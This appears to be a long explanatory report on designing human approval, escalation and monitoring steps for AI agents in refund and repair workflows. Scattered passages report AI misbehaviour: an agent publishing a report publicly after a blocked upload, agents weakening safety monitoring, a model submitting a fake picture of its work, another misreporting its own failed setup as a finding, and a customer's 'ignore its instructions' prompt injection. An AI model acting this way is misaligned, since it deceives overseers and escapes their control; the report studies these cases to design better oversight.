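The software sends the task to a role, such as the service manager on duty, so that the workflow doesn't depend on one person. The map also defines what the person receives and what they can send back. The manager might see the sensor reading, the machine's repair history and the price of a visit, and choose between "send" and "do not send". A warehouse employee who inspects returned shoes might choose between "unworn", "worn" and "not our product". A typed comment alone, such as "probably fine, but ask about the box", would leave the software's next step unclear.

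Each permitted answer needs its own route. If the map shows only what happens after "send", a refused visit leaves the case stuck and the customer waiting. Oracle A-Team includes refusal in its list of tests. After a refusal, the software should change no records, and the person who made the request should hear the result.

The facts may also change during the pause. The customer might cancel, or a colleague might pay the refund by hand. Before any step that changes a record, Oracle A-Team advises checking that the software has the right record, that the user has permission, that any required approval has arrived and that the action hasn't already happened. The last check prevents a common kind of duplicate, in which the software books a technician, doesn't receive the confirmation and tries again, so two technicians turn up.

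Developers usually write these pauses into each application separately, so a company's refund and repair workflows can easily have different spending limits and different approvers. Cheng and Cheng propose moving the pauses into a shared service. The AI agent sends this service a request containing the state of the task, the proposed action, the agent's confidence, any constraints and the criteria for the decision. The service determines whether a person needs to see the request. If so, it looks up who currently holds the right role and contacts that person through a suitable channel, perhaps a text message for an urgent case and email for a routine one. The possible answers include approve, reject and defer.

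The agent can poll the service, asking repeatedly until there is a result, or it can supply a callback address to which the service sends the result. Polling creates more traffic, but it works for an agent on a closed network that outside systems can't reach. In both cases the workflow resumes where it stopped.

The reply to a polling agent also shows whether a person or an automated rule made the decision, so anyone who later reads "approved" in the logs can tell which it was. A shared service lets a company change a $200 limit once instead of in 12 applications. But a mistake in that limit would affect all 12, and an outage of the service would stop every workflow that needs an answer from it. Cheng and Cheng describe an architecture and report no experiment with it, so it is unclear whether the advantages outweigh the risks in practice.

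Even a well-designed map can name the wrong person. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) draws on two engineers' diaries about building a customer-support chatbot and interviews with eight AI experts. It reports that authority over decisions shifted with people's expertise, their confidence in the system's output and the task, and frequently went beyond formal roles. This evidence is about developing AI systems, not handling individual cases, but something similar could happen on a repair desk. If the service manager forwards every difficult dispatch to a senior engineer and then clicks on whatever the engineer recommends, the log will show the manager's name on decisions the engineer made.

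### When nobody answers

A workflow that pauses for a person also needs a rule for what happens if that person doesn't respond. Cheng and Cheng set no deadline, so a deferred request could stay open indefinitely. Oracle A-Team says the software can keep checking for a pending approval, but wants designers to set how often it checks, the maximum number of checks and what happens after the last one. The software can then keep the case on hold, give the task to someone else, cancel the request or go ahead without an answer.

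When a person doesn't answer, whether the workflow should stop or proceed depends on how much harm each mistake would do. For a pair of returned shoes, waiting delays the customer's refund by a few days, while paying without an inspection might cost the shop $240. For a vibrating machine, sending the technician without an answer may be the better default if an unnecessary visit costs $400 and a failed bearing would halt a production line overnight. The same company could sensibly set different defaults for these two workflows.

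The software can often do part of a task while it waits for the manager to reply. For example, it could hold a technician's slot that it can cancel free of charge, or prepare the refund without paying it. Oracle A-Team recommends this kind of fallback when the software can't complete an action, as long as it tells the user what it has and hasn't done.

Letting a workflow proceed when the reviewer doesn't respond weakens the human check when people are busiest. Suppose a manager can review 32 dispatches a day. If 36 come in, four technicians go out without review. If a heatwave brings 64, 32 do. Unless the log distinguishes "approved" from "timed out", all 64 will appear to have passed the approval step. If the workflow waits for approval instead, the company at least notices the shortage of review time, because at 36 dispatches a day the queue grows by 20 in a five-day week.

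Passing the task to a deputy can solve this if the deputy has the authority and information to decide. The software also has to close the manager's copy of the task. Otherwise the deputy might approve the visit at 10:02 and the manager refuse it at 10:05, after the booking has gone through. Designers also need to specify which hours count. A four-hour limit that starts at 5 pm on a Friday runs out at 9 pm, when both the manager and the deputy may be at home.

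A complete rule is still short: "The service manager must approve each visit. After 30 minutes without an answer, the task moves to the deputy. After two hours, the software books the visit, records that nobody approved it and notifies both."

### How fixed steps compare with advice, approval and escalation

The technician example is also an approval, so it differs from human-in-command in how much the person reviews. The service manager checks one planned decision instead of the AI system's complete output, and never sees what the software does next. The manager's approval therefore does not prevent the software from then booking an electrician for a worn bearing.

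Fixed steps make staffing predictable. If 300 parcels come back each day and an inspection takes four minutes, the shop needs 20 hours of inspection a day, or about three people. Escalations are harder to plan for, because a new product or a confusing policy change can suddenly make the software escalate many more cases. With AI advice, employees work on every case from start to finish, and with approval they review a proposal for every customer. Wulf and colleagues rate human-in-command as the most demanding mode per item and suggest it for low-volume queues. They expect escalation to bring long quiet periods and short bursts of hard work. They leave human-in-the-process out of this comparison, probably because the workload depends entirely on the step, which could be inspecting a shoe or judging a $50,000 repair.

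A fixed step also produces a consistent audit trail. Every case should contain the same entry with a name, a time and an answer, so a missing entry means something went wrong. With AI advice, the log shows who closed the case but not necessarily which suggestions the employee relied on. With escalation, cases that never reached a person have only the software's own record. The British planning software that Malmqvist and Barber describe keeps an unusually complete log, which links the suggested redactions, the officer's selections, their positions on the page and a digital fingerprint of the final file.

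Many companies seem to be far from that standard. *AI agents are joyriding through production environments* (Wagner, 2026) reports on a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that businesses let AI agents change code and live systems but can't trace the agents or stop them quickly. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and benefits from such findings. Still, the findings matter for every fixed step, because the step protects nothing if the agent can reach the payment system by another route. Oracle A-Team therefore advises enforcing approvals and permissions with ordinary program rules instead of relying on the AI model's reasoning.

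The main disadvantage of a fixed step is that it treats easy and hard cases alike. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 technician visits in a month, 100 of them unnecessary because someone could solve the problem by phone. The figures below are invented but plausible, and show how three designs might compare.

| Design | Visits the manager reviews | Unnecessary visits among them | Time at three minutes each |
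|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step before every visit | 1,000 | 100 | 50 hours |
| Fixed step before visits costing over $1,000 | 200 | 30 | 10 hours |
| Escalation when the software's confidence is low | 150 | 70 | 7.5 hours |

With a human step before every visit, the manager spends 45 of the 50 hours on visits that were fine. The price limit saves most of that time but lets through 70 unnecessary visits, because cheap visits can be unnecessary too. Escalation looks best on these figures, since it misses only the 30 visits where the software was wrong with high confidence.

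But those 30 are also the strongest argument for a fixed step, because it doesn't rely on the software to spot its own doubtful cases, as escalation does. If the software became overconfident after an update, escalations might fall from 150 to 40 without anyone noticing, while the manager with the fixed step would still receive all 1,000 visits. The manager could still miss errors, and approval fatigue is a real risk when nine out of ten visits are fine. A company could reasonably use both, with a fixed step for expensive visits and escalation for the rest.

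The price limit shows that fixed human steps and escalation can overlap. A map that sends only some cases to a person works much like an escalation rule. The practical difference is that a fixed step gives the person one defined task and then returns the case to the software, while an escalation may hand over the whole case.

A fixed step also catches problems only where the designers expected them. If a customer mentions a smell of gas in the first message and the software files the case as a routine vibration fault, the manager may see only an ordinary request for a visit next Thursday. It may be getting harder to predict where such problems will occur. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and concluded that it still does much worse than people at parts of many tasks, but that these gaps are hard to describe because they no longer come from simple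 errors or made-up facts.

### Which tasks people keep, and why

The clearest reason for keeping a person is that the task is physical, such as opening the box at a returns desk. Wulf and colleagues use Microsoft's maintenance software as their human-out-of-the-loop example, but the label covers only deciding on the work and arranging it. A technician still does the maintenance by hand. For a similar reason, Mollick leaves physical work and dealing with other people out of his definition of artificial general intelligence, and points out that in most jobs using a computer is one task among many.

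In other cases software could easily do the task, but a person has the legal authority. In the planning offices that Malmqvist and Barber describe, the officer who confirms each redaction remains legally accountable for it. The officer also checks details such as a document's title, date and scale before they enter the council's records. Planning and data protection laws create the duties to publish documents and protect personal information, and the designers chose item-by-item confirmation as the way to meet them. Other statutes require a person to make a particular decision.

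Oracle A-Team lists exceptions to policy among the cases where software may have enough information to propose an action but shouldn't carry it out alone. For example, a customer might return a coat four days after a 30-day return window closes because she was in hospital. An AI system can check the rule, take her reason into account and draft a kind reply. An employee could grant the exception without changing the policy, but an AI system that grants it will presumably do the same for everyone with a similar story, and the shop will have a new returns policy that no manager chose. This argument is about who should set policy. Oracle's engineers offer it as design advice, without data on whether employees make better exceptions than software does.

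The service manager's decision about the technician also involves a value judgment. If two machines fail and only one technician is free, the software can estimate what each hour of delay will cost each customer, but it can't determine from those estimates whether a small workshop's standstill should count as much as a large factory's proportionally smaller loss. Someone has to decide that, just as the physician in Natarajan and colleagues' example had to weigh a patient's acute pain against the risk of steroids in diabetes.

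Companies also tend to keep people available for distressed customers. Salesforce's monitoring screen, which Wulf and colleagues use as their human-on-the-loop example, shows supervisors indicators of the customer's mood so they can transfer upset customers to an employee. A shop that wanted a fixed step could require an employee to call every customer whose complaint involves an injury. The Salesforce product is evidence that companies want to be able to transfer upset customers to a person, but not that a person helps them more. Any benefit may come partly from the employee's power to apologise for the company and bend a rule, and the shop could withhold that power from its staff as easily as from its software.

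The last group is acts that are expensive or hard to undo. When a planning officer confirms a redaction, the editing tool removes the underlying text instead of covering it, and a further check makes sure that nobody can recover it. Missing a redaction is worse than making an unnecessary one, because a home address that has been online for a day may already have been copied. The agents in the Palo Alto Networks survey can change live systems, where a bad change reaches customers immediately. Having a person confirm such acts first gives the company a chance to stop an error while that is still easy.

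Companies often have several reasons for assigning a step to a person. Sending a technician, for example, costs money, requires a value judgment and leads to physical work. Recording the reasons for each human step is still useful, because they determine what would have to change before the company could remove the step.

### Choosing between the modes

Wulf and colleagues recommend choosing a mode based on four factors: the task's complexity and novelty, the risk, the AI system's reliability, and the human operator's state, including workload and fatigue. Their advice is plausible, but other evidence raises problems with each factor.

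They suggest full automation for simple, repetitive tasks and human-augmented or human-in-command work for complex and new ones. But their two machine-fault examples describe nearly the same job but assign it to different modes. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed suggest that it is more useful to ask whether the person or the AI system does the task better alone. The time a task takes people is also an unreliable guide. In programming, longer tasks tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that this pattern did not hold for a broad set of freelance projects.

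Wulf and colleagues assign the most dangerous tasks to human-in-command, so that a person checks every output. This advice is sound only if reviewers reliably catch errors, and the testers and doctors in the planted-error studies did not. We can judge from a task's risk how much harm an error would do, but not which arrangement would prevent it.

Wulf and colleagues attach an untested figure of 95% accuracy for full automation to the reliability factor. It is also unclear whether the 95% refers to requests understood or to refunds decided correctly.

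A simple calculation shows why no single percentage can work. Keep *a*, *d* and *f* from the approval formula (the AI's accuracy, and the reviewer's rates of correcting wrong proposals and spoiling right ones). Let *L* be the cost of a wrong proposal that goes through, *M* the cost of spoiling a right one and *c* the cost of one review. The human step pays for itself if

(1 − *a*)*dL* > *c* + *afM*

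Suppose an unnecessary visit costs $400, a review costs $2, and the manager stops 60% of the unnecessary visits but also refuses 3% of the necessary ones. At a company where a refused visit only means a second phone call and a delay worth $100, the review saves money until the software is right about 98% of the time. At a company where it means an idle production line at $5,000, the review saves money only until about 61%. A 95% threshold for removing the review is therefore too low for the first company and far too high for the second, even if their software and managers perform identically. The calculation assumes that *d* and *f* stay the same as accuracy rises, which is optimistic if managers become less attentive when most proposals are good. It also leaves out any reason for the review other than cost.

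Reliability standards differ even more in other industries. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecoms, defence, banking and government. One, a software architect for driver-assistance systems, works towards a rate of one failure per 100 million hours. A refund desk doesn't need to be that reliable, but no one could sell a car that got only 95% of its braking decisions right.

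The fourth factor, the operator's workload, is the easiest to check in advance. Reviewing 1,000 cases a day at three minutes each takes 50 hours, so one clerk can't do it, even if the process map requires it. Fatigue is harder to predict, so a company would have to measure it in its own staff.

Two of the researchers in the interview study, Bosch and Olsson, had earlier ranked companies on a five-level ladder of autonomy. After the interviews, the team replaced the ladder with eight separate dimensions, including how much authority the AI has, how well the surrounding system contains it and how people oversee it. Bosch and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that problems arise when these don't fit together. For example, an agent with wide authority is dangerous if it is weakly contained, and heavy checking makes an agent with little authority needlessly slow. Separate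 dimensions fit the examples above better than a ladder does, since a company can give software full control over scheduling and none over payments.

A proper test of these factors would run the same work under several modes and compare errors, time and cost. Until someone does that for service work, a company can run a small version itself by sending a random tenth of its technician visits to the manager for approval and letting the rest proceed. An engineer could then judge both groups without knowing which visits the manager had reviewed.

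### How the line moves

Software will soon be able to do some of the tasks that people keep today. The Remote Labor Index tracks how quickly this is happening for freelance work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 real projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. The projects include 3D modelling, architecture, video and data analysis, and took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An AI agent does each project by itself, and human evaluators compare the result with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work at least as good.

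When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* records a rise to 4.17% and then to 15.8%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Press reports in July 2026 gave 16.1%, based on the 218 projects Fable 5 had attempted before US export controls interrupted the test. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the best rate about 13 months earlier.

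Better models are only part of the cause. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, 新智元 reports. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other new models. A company that decided to keep a human step after testing an AI system a year ago might therefore get a different result now, either from a newer model or from the same model with a better setup.

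Grading is one task that people have kept. The Center tried replacing its human graders with AI graders, which ranked the new models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. An AI system that can't reliably do a job may also be unable to tell whether another system has done it.

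The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its employees' work. In its October test, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this still counts as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

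The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. Someone who read only the write-up might well have believed it, which is a good reason to have a person check an experiment's set-up before it runs.

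Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. A company choosing software for its refund desk would evidently learn more from trying it on old refund cases than from general test scores.

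Neither project covered customer service. Handling a refund takes minutes and follows written rules, so software may well do it far more reliably than it designs a building. The speed of change still carries over, as does the gap between doing most of a task and finishing it. If software gets 65% of a job right, someone still has to find and repair the other 35%. It often makes more sense to split the job and automate the parts the software can finish.

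Epoch did this with basic charts. Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, so the group dropped the task from its test and now partly automates it in daily work. The support chatbot that Suksakul and colleagues studied took over some of the answering, but support staff took on the work of keeping its answers correct. The first version answered from product manuals, and its replies often differed from how staff solved problems. The developers rebuilt it around procedures written by people and gave staff a tool for updating topics, recording unanswered questions and finding gaps.

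In the planning offices, an officer must approve the system's suggestions however well it performs. Malmqvist and Barber use officers' decisions to improve the system, but they designed it so that it never learns to approve its own suggestions. Cheng and Cheng would treat a long run of approvals as a sign that a company could automate the decision. In the planning offices, it is only a sign that the suggestions are good, and the officer is still needed because he or she answers for what the council publishes.

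A company can tell the two kinds of step apart by asking whether it would still want a person there if the software never made a mistake. For the shoe inspection, the answer is probably no. The shop can remove that step if a camera becomes as good as the warehouse staff at recognising worn soles, so it should set a date to test this again. The answer may be yes for a decision that someone must be able to defend to a customer, a court or a council. That person needs enough time and information to refuse, because an officer who can only click "confirm" will be blamed for decisions the software made.

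## What triggers an escalation to a person

A fixed human step applies to every case that reaches it. Under human-in-the-loop, most refunds never reach an employee, so a trigger has to select the few that should. The trigger can be a request from the customer, a match with a fixed rule, doubt reported by the AI system, an alarm from separate monitoring software, or a supervisor's decision to step in. These triggers use different information, so they miss different cases.

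### Requests from the customer

The simplest trigger is a customer's request for a person. The software checks each message for such a request and, when it finds one, transfers the chat or opens a ticket for an employee. A check that only looks for words like "agent" and "human" would miss "Is anyone actually reading this?" It would also escalate the chat of a customer who types "agent" out of habit, even when the software could have given the delivery date in ten seconds.

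The software may also recognise the request and answer it with a phone number. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into automated checks, includes a test of customer-service replies that doesn't count giving a phone number as an escalation. To count, a reply must transfer the customer, create a ticket that a human specialist will handle, promise that a person will be in touch, or link to an immediate live chat.

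The law gives customers a right to ask for a person in some situations, so a company can't always treat a customer's request as an optional trigger. But this trigger only works for errors that customers notice and mind. For example, someone who receives a $240 refund for shoes they never sent back has no reason to ask for an employee.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule escalates any case that meets a condition the designers wrote in advance. The shop might escalate any refund above $200, any message that mentions an injury, any payment it can't reverse, and any action the software lacks authority to take. The same facts always produce the same result.

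OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests attaching such rules to the agent's tools. Designers rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can then make the agent pause. Looking up an order would be low risk, and paying a refund would probably be high risk.

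Oracle A-Team advises placing each check directly after the step that introduces the risk. For example, after the software reads an invoice, it should check that the items add up to the total. After it searches for a record, it needs separate routes for no match, one match, several matches and a record that the user isn't allowed to see. If there are several matches, the software might only need to ask the customer which order they mean, without involving an employee.

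A broad rule can easily escalate too many actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, and gives sending an email to a customer as an example. Nearly half of all actions taken through the interface are in software engineering, where few steps involve a customer. On a refund desk, every case ends with a message to a customer, so a rule that escalates all irreversible actions would escalate every case. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a reviewer leads to rubber-stamp approvals, and recommends pausing only where a person's judgment would change the outcome.

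A narrow rule triggers too few escalations. A $200 refund limit, for example, misses a series of smaller refunds to the same customer unless the software adds them up.

### Doubt reported by the AI system

The AI system can also escalate if its confidence in its own next step is below a threshold. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for agents to contact people, with three triggers: low confidence, an irreversible action, and an agent that is stuck in a loop or has used up its permitted number of steps. In each case, the person receives the reason for the escalation, the context and a description of what they need to do.

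Liang and colleagues show how these triggers work together in a demonstration where an agent repairs a simulated online checkout service. The agent found two configuration files and couldn't tell which one was active, so its confidence in editing either fell below the threshold of 0.8. It looked up an available engineer with the right expertise and sent him a message with a button for each file. After he chose one, the agent made the repair, but it had to contact him again before restarting the servers because restarting was on a list of critical actions. One demonstration can't show whether 0.8 is a good threshold.

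An agent can report doubt without a number. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), the agent declares that it is abstaining and picks a category, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit to its authority. The categories help the company find what to fix. If half of the shop's abstentions are policy conflicts, the returns policy probably needs rewriting.

The protocol also lets an agent escalate a single decision. If a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling only one, the agent can ask an employee a question with set answers. If nobody replies in time, it can use a default answer. The agent then completes the task itself.

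A confidence threshold triggers escalation too often if it is set too high or the AI system is underconfident, and too rarely if the system is overconfident. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the best threshold from the cost of a person's time and the cost of a mistake, but the calculation is useful only if the system's reported confidence is reasonably accurate.

### Combining the conditions

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, joins three conditions in one rule. The AI system escalates if and only if

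*p* < *τ*, or *x* is in *I*, or *k* > *B*

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the action will succeed, and *τ* is the confidence threshold, the lowest estimate at which the system may act alone. The proposed action is *x*, and *I* is the set of irreversible actions. The cost is *k*, and *B* is the most the system may spend without asking.

Suppose the shop sets *τ* at 0.80 and *B* at $200, and the AI system rates the $240 refund 93% likely to be right. The confidence condition is not met, because 0.93 is above 0.80. The cost condition is met, because $240 is more than $200, so the refund goes to an employee. With only a confidence check, the shop would have paid it. Small changes to the case change the result:

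| Refund | Confidence below 0.80? | On the irreversible list? | Above $200? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240 to the original card, rated 0.93 | No | No | Yes | Escalate |
| $190 to the original card, rated 0.93 | No | No | No | Pay |
| $190 to the original card, rated 0.74 | Yes | No | No | Escalate |
| $190 to a new bank account, rated 0.93 | No | Yes | No | Escalate |

The table assumes the shop lists payments to new accounts as irreversible, but not refunds to the original card. Strictly speaking, the shop can't take those refunds back either. But if it listed them, every card refund would need an employee, and the workflow would become human-in-command.

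Any one condition is enough to trigger an escalation, so adding a condition can never reduce the number of escalations. If low confidence applies to 120 of 1,000 refunds, the spending limit to 150 and the irreversible list to 20, employees will receive between 150 and 290 cases, depending on how much the groups overlap. If a company adds a condition after every incident, its staff may eventually be approving nearly everything.

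The fixed conditions are useful because they don't depend on *p*. Suppose the AI system matches a customer's message to the wrong order and is 97% sure that the shop owes $240. A confidence threshold of 80%, or even 95%, lets the payment through. The spending limit still stops it because $240 is more than $200, however confident the system is. Oracle A-Team advises enforcing approvals with ordinary program rules for the same reason.

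The rule works only if it takes the amount from the payment request itself. If it uses the AI system's summary instead, and the summary lists $24 rather than $240, the refund goes through without review. The employee still has to notice that the order is wrong, which reviewers often fail to do.

Fixed limits can't stop small errors either, but they cap the cost of each one. If an AI confidently gets 40 of 1,000 refunds wrong, and a $200 limit sends eight of those to a person, the other 32 still go out, costing the shop at most $6,400 in total.

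### Alarms from separate monitoring software

A monitor is software, separate from the AI system, that reads the conversation, the proposed actions or both, and estimates whether something is going wrong. It can then call in a person or block the action.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on its shopping site Taobao, in which an AI system handled 11,069 chats about standard problems under human supervision. A monitor escalated 44.1% of these chats to a person because the request was beyond what the AI system could do, and 8.6% because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Supervisors took over another 12.3% before the monitor raised an alarm, and the AI system finished the remaining 35.0% alone.

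About two-thirds of the chats went to a person, although Alibaba had classified all of them as suitable for AI. The monitor may have been too sensitive, or the AI system may have been weak. It's impossible to tell which from the shares alone, because nobody knows how the escalated chats would have ended without a person. The software and the models behind it have also improved a lot since 2024.

An alarm can also come too late. The frustration alarms tended to fire late in the chat, after the customer's mood had worsened, while the technical alarms and the supervisors' own interventions came much earlier. Staff had less success with chats escalated by a frustration alarm.

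Other monitors block an action first and involve a person only if that doesn't help. Cursor, a coding tool, has a mode in which an AI classifier reviews actions that Cursor's fixed rules don't cover. The classifier blocks about 4% of these actions and sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once.

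Claude Code's automated check works similarly. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. But when the safety company Apollo Research tested the check with artificial attacks, the check missed 12% of them, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it.

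Designers also have to decide which alerts a person should see. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a customer tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. The safety checks flag the message, and the system replies that it can't process the request and invites the customer to try again. This stops the refund, but a shop would probably want an employee to know about the attempt.

### Rules that count failures

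A monitor can be as simple as a counter. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. The second limit is necessary because an agent might never reach the first. For example, if the check repeatedly blocks two actions and then permits one, it never blocks three in a row, but it reaches 20 blocks at the 29th action.

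A total also has problems because it ignores the length of the session. In a session with 1,000 reviewed actions, a 2% block rate is enough to reach 20 blocks, even if the agent solved each problem by itself.

Roitman's book includes a program that stops an agent after 50 steps, or if it uses the same tool with exactly the same details twice within five calls. The repetition rule could stop an agent too early on a refund desk, where checking a delivery record twice is reasonable if the parcel is due that morning. It could also miss an agent that is stuck but changes one word in its search each time. Roitman therefore also suggests checking whether the agent has made any progress over the last few steps.

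When the program detects a loop, it asks the user to clarify the request. A customer who has already explained the problem clearly may not be able to help, so the shop would need to add a way to pass the request to an employee.

### The dispute over frustration and failure counts

Some training material for developers advises against several of these triggers. *Exam Overview*, an unofficial guide to a certification exam on Anthropic's models, lists common wrong answers. They include escalating because of the customer's mood or the AI's self-reported confidence, and using an arbitrary step limit as the main way to stop an agent. The guide recommends escalating complex tasks and cases that the policy doesn't cover. Educative's *Introduction to Claude Certification* similarly recommends escalating because of policy gaps and explicit requests rather than negative sentiment.

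The objection to using sentiment as a trigger is that a customer's mood is a poor indicator of how difficult the case is. A furious customer may only want to know where a refund is, which the software can look up in seconds, while a polite one may ask for an exception that no policy covers. If the shop escalates on mood alone, it sends the refund question to an employee and leaves the exception request to the software.

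The Alibaba experiment partly supports this objection, since the frustration alarm fired too late to help much. But supervisors often stepped in at early signs of frustration, so mood does seem useful if someone acts on it soon enough. A sensible compromise might be to use a sentiment score to move a chat to the top of a supervisor's screen and let the supervisor decide what to do. The Alibaba experiment did not compare that arrangement with automatic escalation.

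The sources disagree less about failure counts than they seem to. *Exam Overview* objects to step limits as the *main* way to end an agent's work, preferring the signal a model gives when it has finished, but this leaves room for a limit as a backup. Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents*, a summary of OpenAI's guide, reports that OpenAI wants people to intervene when an agent repeatedly fails, and Anthropic uses failure counts in its own product. A count is a useful backup because it works even when the agent gives no sign of being stuck.

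### Supervisors who step in

In the human-on-the-loop mode, a supervisor's judgment triggers the escalation. The supervisor can catch problems that no rule covers, but only if they are looking at the right chat.

At Alibaba, each AI-run chat had a designated worker who supervised it while also handling other customers. These workers started 1,362 of the 7,195 escalations, or 19%. Alibaba had added the automated alarms because workers had limited attention for monitoring chats. Pay may also have discouraged workers from stepping in, since taking over a chat from the AI system meant more work for the same money.

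Supervisors also need enough time to act. If the software pays a refund two seconds after deciding on it, a supervisor can only find out afterwards. A shop that relies on supervision therefore needs a delay before each payment, as in the veto design. Supervisors can also step in too often, for example if they distrust the software and take over chats it would have finished correctly.

The best data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning that the user did not approve individual actions. Among users with around 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

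Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with new users approving each action and experienced users letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The number of interruptions also doesn't measure how many problems users missed. The figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making its automated check the default.

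Claude stopped to ask questions too. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The reasons for the two kinds of stop were different:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
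| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude sorted these reasons into groups, so the percentages are approximate. Still, they suggest that the two triggers complement each other. Claude asked about choices and gaps it had recognised, while users most often supplied facts or corrections it hadn't asked for. However, Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

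Software is also easier to supervise than most work, because people can test it by running it. A supervisor on a refund desk can't test a refund that way, and may have to read the whole chat to judge whether the customer deserves one.

### When the AI system doesn't ask for help

*Act or Escalate?* points out that whenever an agent acts, it has implicitly decided not to escalate. This is the main weakness of relying on the AI system to call for help, because if it misreads the returns policy, that mistake can lead it to issue the wrong refund and also make it highly confident that the refund is right.

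Where the escalation rule is stored also matters. Under Roitman's sample instructions for an agent, the model must escalate if its confidence is below a threshold, so escalation depends on the model estimating its confidence correctly and following the instruction. Roitman's sample program has a stronger safeguard, because it requires a person's approval before running any tool that designers have marked as needing it. Cheng and Cheng propose a shared service that would hold all the escalation conditions, including one for cases unlike those the system has encountered before. They would also tighten the conditions if people often overrule the agent.

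A separate control works only if the agent can't change it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Missed escalations are hard to find because they look like ordinary closed cases. The test in *SCOPE* checks whether the whole conversation justified an escalation and whether the final reply made one. A chat passes if both are true or neither is, so unnecessary escalations fail as well as missed ones. But a single pass rate can mislead. If 50 of 1,000 chats need a person, an AI system that never escalates still passes 95% of the time.

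The shop should therefore count the two errors separately. Oracle A-Team also recommends tracking different kinds of escalation separately. To find missed escalations, an employee could check a random sample of 200 refunds that went through without human review. If six should have been escalated, the shop can expect roughly 30 missed escalations in every 1,000 such refunds, and the details of those six will show which trigger should have fired.

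## How to set an uncertainty threshold

The shop's 80% threshold was arbitrary. A company can calculate a better one by comparing the cost of asking an employee with the average cost of letting the AI system act alone.

### The basic cost rule

Let *c* be the cost of a human review, *w* the cost of a wrong automated action and *p* the probability that the AI system is right. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so acting costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average. Escalating costs *c*, assuming for now that the employee always decides correctly. Escalation is cheaper when *c* < (1 − *p*)*w*, which rearranges to

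*p* < 1 − *c*/*w*

Suppose a review takes $6 of an employee's time and a wrong refund decision costs the shop $60 on average, including the work of sorting it out. The threshold is then 1 − 6/60 = 0.90. For a refund rated 0.93, the expected cost of acting is $4.20, so a $6 review isn't worth it. For one rated 0.85, the expected cost is $9, so the review is worth it.

This is a version of Chow's 1970 rejection rule, which came from work on reducing a recognition system's errors by letting it sometimes decline to answer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) state the rule with the cost of an error set to 1 and the cost of declining set to *c*, so the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. Dividing both of the shop's costs by $60 gives the same threshold of 0.90.

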